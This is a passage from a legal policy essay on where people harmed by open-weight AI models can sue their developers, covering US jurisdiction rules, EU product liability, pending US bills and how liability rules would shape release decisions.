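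A Chinese developer of open-weight models could easily have made the same filing to protect its name, and the filing might now count against it in a federal claim. MiniMax itself gives away the weights of some of its models, but a person hurt by someone using those weights would usually have only a state-law claim, to which the rule does not apply. MiniMax also had a reason to appear in court that the Hangzhou company lacks, because it sells subscriptions and a default judgment could have disrupted its American business.

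The YouTubers' suit against ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, raised no dispute over jurisdiction or service. Three YouTube creators filed it in San Francisco on 23 December 2025, alleging that the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect videos for training its video models. They named ByteDance Inc., the group's American company, and served it in Sacramento. In its motion of 1 April 2026, ByteDance (2026) argued that the creators had suffered no injury they could sue over and that the statute they relied on did not cover YouTube's restrictions. It filed a similar motion against the amended complaint in July. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case that autumn.

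Suing the American affiliate lets a plaintiff avoid the treaty and Rule 4(k)(2), but it can weaken the claim itself. ByteDance Inc. also argued that the complaint did not show that it had circumvented anything, especially in the United States. If engineers in Beijing trained a model and published its weights, the American affiliate could argue that it did neither.

### The European Union's answer: someone inside the Union

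A legislature can avoid much of this trouble by making a party within its courts' reach answer for the foreign developer. The European Union does so in Directive 2024/2853, its revised law on defective products, which member states must write into national law. The directive covers software, whether downloaded or used online, and treats its developer as the manufacturer. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. People will dispute whether it covers a model posted on Hugging Face before that date and downloaded afterward, because it isn't obvious whether a new download puts a new product on the market.

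If a manufacturer is outside the Union, an injured person can also claim against the importer, who places the foreign product on the Union's market, and against the manufacturer's authorised representative, a person in the Union with a written mandate to act for it. If neither exists, the firm that stores, packs or dispatches the product is liable. When the victim can't identify any of these parties, a distributor can become liable if it doesn't name one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

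These categories suit physical goods better than downloads. Suppose the neighbour and his attacker live in Munich. The attacker downloaded the file for his own use, so he placed nothing on the market and is not an importer. The English *Getty* ruling on downloads does not help here, because Mrs Justice Smith did not have to decide who the importer was. Hugging Face does not pack or dispatch anything in the ordinary sense, and a court will need to decide whether it counts as a distributor or a marketplace.

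The representative is more promising. The Union's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one. It exempts open-source models, except the most capable ones, which it classifies as posing systemic risk. It presumes that risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A large Chinese developer may therefore have to appoint a representative in the Union, who may then be liable for defects in the model. The Act did not create the role for this purpose, so a representative would probably dispute liability.

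The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This would usually exempt a student's model but probably not a company's, because the directive treats even a free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of business. The explanatory recitals list charging a price and using people's personal data as signs of commercial activity. A developer would also have to show that its model is open-source. The recitals describe open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and pass on, and a licence that bans certain uses hardly fits that description. If a company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, the company is liable for the model's defects.

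Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer too. Gomes therefore places liability for modified models on the people who deploy them. In the Munich case, that would be the German stranger, whom the courts can easily reach. But he posted his altered copy for free as a private person, so the open-source exemption may protect him. In that case, the neighbour would be left with the Hangzhou company, whose liability is not reduced merely because a third party's act contributed to the harm. He would still have to prove that its original model was defective, and then collect the money in China.

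### American bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would require foreign developers to appoint an agent to receive lawsuits before making an AI system available in the United States. The agent would have to be a permanent U.S. resident and accept the role in writing, and the Attorney General would publish a register of agents. The neighbour could then look up the Hangzhou company's agent and hand over the papers without using the treaty.

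Receiving legal papers is not consent to jurisdiction, and the bill has no provision for that consent. The penalty also fits open weights badly. A foreign developer without an agent "may not deploy" its system in the United States, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction. But the bill defines a deployer as someone who uses or operates a system, and a company that only uploads weights could argue that it does neither.

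Two other provisions would help the neighbour more. One is a federal right to sue developers for careless design that causes physical injury, among other harms. His claim would then arise under federal law, so Rule 4(k)(2) would let a court count all 450,000 American downloads and the upload to New York. After *Fuld*, Congress could perhaps drop the need for national contacts, but the bill does not do so. The other provision is the bill's main defence for altered products, which is narrow. A developer escapes strict liability for harm that a substantial modification alone caused, and a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably anticipate it. The Hangzhou company's permissive licence authorised changes to the model, and people in the field expect users to strip safeguards.

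Under the other provision, a deployer "may be held liable to the same extent" as the developer if the developer is beyond the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer. A Nashville company that ran the Hangzhou model for its customers would take on the developer's liability for their injuries. It could seek repayment from the Hangzhou developer, but it would face the same difficulties as the neighbour. In the neighbour's case, the only deployer is the attacker, whom he can already sue. A host that only stores the files may not count as a deployer, because it does not obviously use or operate them.

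BillTrack50 lists the bill's last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

The SAFE AI Act is a 2026 discussion draft, apparently the one announced in a 19 November press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is unclear whether the draft requires an agent for service, as the AI LEAD Act does. If it creates a federal right to sue, victims could use Rule 4(k)(2) even without such an agent, but they would have to serve a Chinese developer through the treaty. The neighbour might not benefit at all, because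 the model did what his attacker intended.

States can create substitutes too. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, published a model state bill in July that treats the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party has substantially altered the model. Parties along a model's value chain could be jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim could collect the whole sum from any one of them. If Tennessee passed such a law, the neighbour would still have no federal claim, so the Hangzhou company would be as hard to sue as before. A Tennessean injured by a Nashville company's unaltered copy could collect the whole sum from that company. The neighbour would probably gain nothing, because the stranger's changes would exempt the developer and no local business had supplied the copy.

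## How each rule would change decisions to release weights

A developer chooses its safeguards, licence and hosting service before anyone is hurt, so at that point what matters is where it expects people to be able to sue. American law could move towards any of four rules:

- Under a home-only rule, victims could sue a developer only where it is incorporated, has its main office or, if a person, lives.
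- Under an earnings rule, they could also sue in any state where the developer makes money from the model, even if the harmful copy was free.
- Under a harm rule, they could sue wherever the injury happened.
- Under a national rule, Congress would give victims a federal claim, and one federal court could hear it if the developer had enough contacts with the country as a whole.

In most states, developers who only upload files already face something close to a home-only rule, and Australia has something like the harm rule. American courts could not adopt the harm rule unless the Supreme Court abandoned *Walden*. A home-only rule would be easier to introduce, because a state legislature can give its courts less power than the Constitution allows. After *Fuld*, Congress could probably enact the national rule, at least for developers that knowingly offer their models to Americans.

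### What a safeguard is worth to the developer

Suppose harm involving the Oregon company's model leads to claims worth $40 million a year, and plaintiffs win a quarter of the cases courts hear. If courts can hear 10 percent of the claims, the company should expect to pay $1 million a year (40 × 0.1 × 0.25). If they can hear 80 percent, it should expect to pay $8 million. The company could spend $3 million a year on a safeguard that halves the number of claims. The Hangzhou company faces the same claims, but plaintiffs can collect only 5 percent of the damages they win against it.

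| Developer | Claims heard | Expected cost a year | Saved by the $3 million safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon company | 10% | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Oregon company | 80% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Hangzhou company | 10% | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Hangzhou company | 80% | $400,000 | $200,000 |

The safeguard pays for itself in only one of these cases, where courts can hear most of the claims and the company has to pay its judgments. The Oregon company breaks even when courts hear 60 percent of the claims. The Hangzhou company would lose money on the safeguard even if courts heard every claim, because it would save only $250,000.

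Legal fees change the result for any company that defends itself in court. If the $40 million consists of forty equal claims and each costs $200,000 to defend, the Oregon company breaks even on the safeguard when courts hear only a third of them. The Hangzhou company can avoid those fees by not appearing in court. But if it appears, as MiniMax did, and courts hear 80% of the claims, the safeguard saves it $3.4 million a year, nearly all in fees, and is worth buying.

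The share of claims that courts hear depends on the money at stake as well as the law. Under a home-only rule, every victim could sue the Oregon company in Oregon, but a victim with a $20,000 loss probably could not find a Portland lawyer willing to work for a share of the award, while one with a $5 million injury probably could.

The weakest assumption in the example is that some safeguard would halve claims. Hosted services have several, but Ramakrishnan reports that research on safeguards that survive in openly released weights has not yet succeeded. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that people can strip a model's protections in minutes with a few dozen training examples. If the best available safeguard cut claims by only a tenth, it would save the Oregon company at most $1 million a year before legal fees, and the company would not pay $3 million for it. The company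 would then have to pay the claims, give the weights to fewer people or not release them. In that case, a rule that lets more victims sue would reduce the number of open models without making the remaining ones much safer.

### Borders that developers have already drawn

Some companies have responded to legal risk by excluding whole countries. In July 2024, Meta said that it would not offer its forthcoming image-reading models in the European Union. The Llama 3.2 licence and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* both contain this exclusion, though Europeans may still use products that contain the models. Meta also restricted downloads. When Llama 3.2 came out, Durner noted in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that its Hugging Face pages displayed a notice that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

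It isn't certain which law prompted Meta to exclude Europeans. ioplus' *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* points to the AI Act's transparency and compliance requirements. Axios reported in 2024 that Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. The GDPR explanation fits better because Meta excluded Europeans only from models that process images. It had licensed Llama 3.1 to them, even though training the largest version took more computation than the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

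In practice the exclusion depends on who the user is, not on where the model runs. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the Union can have its staff in Paris build products with the models and can sell those products to Europeans. The same employees may not use the models for their own projects at home, and a French competitor may not use them at all. European developers therefore bear most of the burden, while a product containing the model can still injure someone in Munich.

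Tencent (2025) goes further by forbidding people, in the licence for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0, to use either the model or its pictures in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. A designer in Chicago who emails a picture to a client in London would seem to be breaking the licence. The main effect may be confusion. In a user forum post, *Hunyuan License?*, Arunderan asked whether someone living in the Union could use Tencent's video model at all, or put its videos on YouTube. But a licence does not stop anyone from downloading. The European Open Source AI Index's *Hunyuan* page lists the weights of a Tencent language model, also released under a Tencent community licence, as available through Hugging Face.

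Tencent gives no reason in the licence for excluding the EU, the UK and South Korea. The AI Act cannot explain the British exclusion, and Tencent was already excluding South Korea on 3 December 2024, a few weeks before the South Korean parliament passed an AI law. All three places have strict data-protection laws, which are a plausible reason, but this is a guess.

Excluding a territory can have some legal value. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, reads the AI Act as applying whenever a model is available in the Union, for instance on Hugging Face. But under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the Union, including use in products meant for sale there, the duties fall on whoever brings the model into the Union as part of a product. Tencent's wording comes close to meeting that condition. Meta's probably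 doesn't, because Meta lets companies based elsewhere sell such products to Europeans.

Civitai, a website where people share image models and altered versions of them, began blocking visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025. It cited the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess risks to their users and keep children away from pornography, and allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. British users lost access to the site unless they had a VPN, which disguises a visitor's location, but they kept the models they had already downloaded and could still get others elsewhere.

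These companies were responding to regulators who can impose large fines, not to lawsuits by injured people. Meta and Tencent also have European businesses they could lose, so they are good evidence only about developers who can be made to pay. Not every such company reacts this way. Alibaba sells to European shoppers, yet it has released many of its Qwen models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which excludes no one.

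### What each kind of developer would probably do

| | Company | University group | Unpaid volunteer | Foreign laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-only rule | Release as now, or move to a state that protects developers | Release as now | Release as now | Release as now |
| Earnings rule | Add safeguards, drop paid access or separate it from the free models | Release without charging | Release, but refuse donations | Give weights away and leave paid access to others |
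| Harm rule | Release in stages, or keep the strongest models closed | Limit access to approved researchers | Publish anonymously or stop | Ignore lawsuits unless it has American assets |
| National rule | Add safeguards and defend in one court | Rely on a research exemption if there is one | Stop, unless exempt | Defend itself if it has American income, otherwise block Americans or ignore the suit |

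These are predictions from incentives, and many developers also care about safety or their reputation for reasons that have nothing to do with lawsuits.

A home-only rule would change release decisions least at first, but it would give states a reason to compete for developers. Suppose Oregon's legislature gave developers immunity for what strangers do with free models, and told Oregon's courts to apply it wherever the injury happened. Under *Allstate v. Hague*, Oregon would probably have enough connection with the dispute to do this, because the company trained and published the model there. The neighbour would then lose in Oregon and be unable to sue in Tennessee. He could still sue a Delaware corporation in Delaware, so the company would need to incorporate in Oregon as well as work there, which start-ups could do quite easily.

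The home-only rule would also require Americans harmed by a Chinese model to sue its developer in China. Ramakrishnan's argument for negligence liability depends on developers weighing the harm they might cause, but under this rule a laboratory in Hangzhou would have almost no legal reason to consider harm in Tennessee.

The earnings rule has a more surprising effect because it depends on the developer's income, which may have little to do with the danger. In the example, if the Oregon company's paid service exposed it to suit across the country, its best choice would be to buy the safeguard. It would then expect to pay $7 million a year, $3 million for the safeguard and $4 million for the remaining claims. If it only gave weights away, it would expect to pay $1 million. The company would therefore do better to close the service if it earned less than $6 million a year in profit before these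 costs. Because the company can monitor the paid service but not the downloaded weights, the rule could remove the safer way of using the model and leave the riskier one.

A larger company would probably keep its customers and buy the safeguard. It might also hand its free models to a separate foundation that sells nothing. The neighbour would then have to show that the foundation was a sham, or that the company still made the decisions. A volunteer could avoid the rule by refusing donations. California is already using donations against Gatalog. A foreign laboratory could avoid the rule by taking no share of the revenue when American cloud companies sell access to its models.

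Under the harm rule, territorial exclusions would lose most of their value. If the Oregon company blocked Tennessee, the man could still get the German stranger's copy, and the injury would still happen in Tennessee. The company could lower its risk only by making the model harder to misuse or by changing who gets the weights. Even with the safeguard, it would expect to pay $7 million a year, so it would release the weights only if the release was worth more than that. It might begin with a small group of testers. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's dangerous abilities may become clear only after release, so starting small gives the developer a chance to find them while it can still withdraw the model.

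The harm rule would be hardest on volunteers. Even a volunteer with a good defence would have to hire a lawyer in Tennessee, and a single default judgment could take their savings. Many would stop releasing weights, and some would publish under a pseudonym. A court could order the hosting service to hand over its account details, but a careful person can leave very few. Anonymous release also harms safety, because researchers who find a flaw have nobody to report it to.

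A university's risk would depend on whether it is public or private. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot be sued in another state's courts without its consent, and state universities usually share that immunity. A group at the University of Oregon would therefore face less risk under the harm rule than a group at Stanford that released the same model. Private universities would probably require approval before a release, or offer weights only to researchers who apply.

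The harm rule's main defect is that it would barely affect a foreign laboratory with no American assets. American developers would release less, and people who wanted open weights would get them from abroad. Gomes predicts a shift of this kind if governments restrict access to open models. Part of the evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. The survey is about workplace bans rather than court jurisdiction, but it suggests that people look for a substitute when they lose a tool they like.

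The national rule would expose American companies to about as many claims as the harm rule, but more predictably. A Tennessee judge's ruling that developers owe no duty in cases like the neighbour's does not bind a judge in Ohio, so under the harm rule a company might need to win the same argument in many states. With a federal claim, one Supreme Court decision could settle the question. Congress could also write exemptions into the statute and require plaintiffs to sue volunteers in the volunteers' home districts. Without such provisions, volunteers would be nearly as badly off as under the harm rule.

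Blocking American users would make more sense for a foreign laboratory under the national rule than under the harm rule, because the national rule would still require contacts with the United States. A laboratory could add the United States to a list like Tencent's and ask the hosting service to refuse American addresses. Americans could still get the model, but the laboratory would have a fair argument that it had not sought them as users. A laboratory that earned nothing from Americans would lose less by blocking them than its American users would, including companies that build on Chinese models and researchers who study them. A laboratory that blocked no one could still ignore a judgment that plaintiffs can enforce only in China.

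### Arguments about liability, and who can be sued

Legal scholars disagree about whether people who give away models should be liable for harm. In most of their arguments, they assume that the developer will be in court.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's charity made no difference to liability, and legislatures later gave donors only limited protection. A 1996 federal law, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) criticizes the assumption that an open-source label brings immunity. Choi traces that assumption to charitable immunity, a largely discredited doctrine that once shielded institutions such as hospitals from negligence suits, and concludes that public benefit does not excuse a donor from taking due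 care.

The comparison is persuasive about duty, but it leaves out jurisdiction. A person who gets food poisoning from a church supper usually lives near the church. People anywhere can download donated weights, and the donor may be a student in Chengdu. If only donors within a court's reach pay damages, Choi's rule falls on American companies and universities, while foreign donors keep in practice the immunity that Choi wants to abolish.

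*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also proposes holding open models to the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. That exemption would matter most to a private university under the harm rule or the national rule, because a researcher whom nobody can sue has no reason to meet the conditions.

In Ramakrishnan's view, a developer who releases weights without a commercial motive almost certainly falls outside product liability, which covers commercial distribution, but still has to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan calls indefensible the belief of some people in the industry that makers of general models should never be liable for misuse, but would also have judges consider the benefits of open release and dismiss many weak claims early. Early dismissal would not solve a developer's jurisdiction problem,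 because under the harm rule the Oregon company would have to travel to Tennessee and hire lawyers there before it could ask for a dismissal.

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. It can cut the risk to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million, or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. Under strict liability, the developer is liable however careful it was, but it can lose only what it owns, so it has reason to buy only the $10 million option. Its total expected cost, including liability, is then $60 million, compared with $75 million for the $50 million option. Negligence gives it more reason to spend $50 million, because it may then escape liability altogether if the court accepts that as reasonable care. The $200 million option would cost the developer more than it saves under either rule,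 even if it guaranteed that the developer would win in court.

Now suppose the developer is abroad and there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will ever have to pay. Its total expected cost is $10 million if it takes no precautions and $15 million if it takes the cheapest one, so it would take none, whichever standard of liability applied.

Critics object that liability favours closed models. De Gregorio argues that broad duties of care, like those in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, weigh more heavily on developers who cannot see or control what people do with their weights. In its answers, Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model, which supports the factual part of this argument. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy adds that AI companies may be unable to buy liability insurance, in which case the richest could cover their own losses but newer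 competitors could not.

Whether liability favours closed models depends on how easily people can sue each kind of developer. Suppose the Oregon company kept its weights private and monitoring stopped three quarters of the misuse, reducing claims to $10 million a year. If the company's accounts and payments let courts hear 80% of those claims, it would expect to pay $2 million, plus the cost of monitoring. Under the harm rule, releasing the weights would cost it $7 million even with the safeguard, and De Gregorio would be right. But if courts could hear only 10% of the claims over free copies, open release would cost $1 million, less than keeping the weights private.

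The difficulty of proving causation also gives developers a perverse incentive to release weights, the riskier choice. Ramakrishnan points out that after a cyberattack, victims will often struggle to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a hosted service can keep records. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly corrects this incentive because a court may find the riskier choice careless, but only a court with jurisdiction over the developer can make that finding.

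*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, in return for protection from tort claims over what their users do. Ball accepts that developers of open models often cannot monitor use, and that nobody can guarantee safeguards once the weights are public, so closed companies would qualify more easily if inspectors required monitoring or guaranteed safeguards. The offer appeals only to developers who fear a lawsuit. The Oregon company might accept it under the harm rule, but the Hangzhou company would have little reason to pay for inspections, because it could already ignore any judgment against it.
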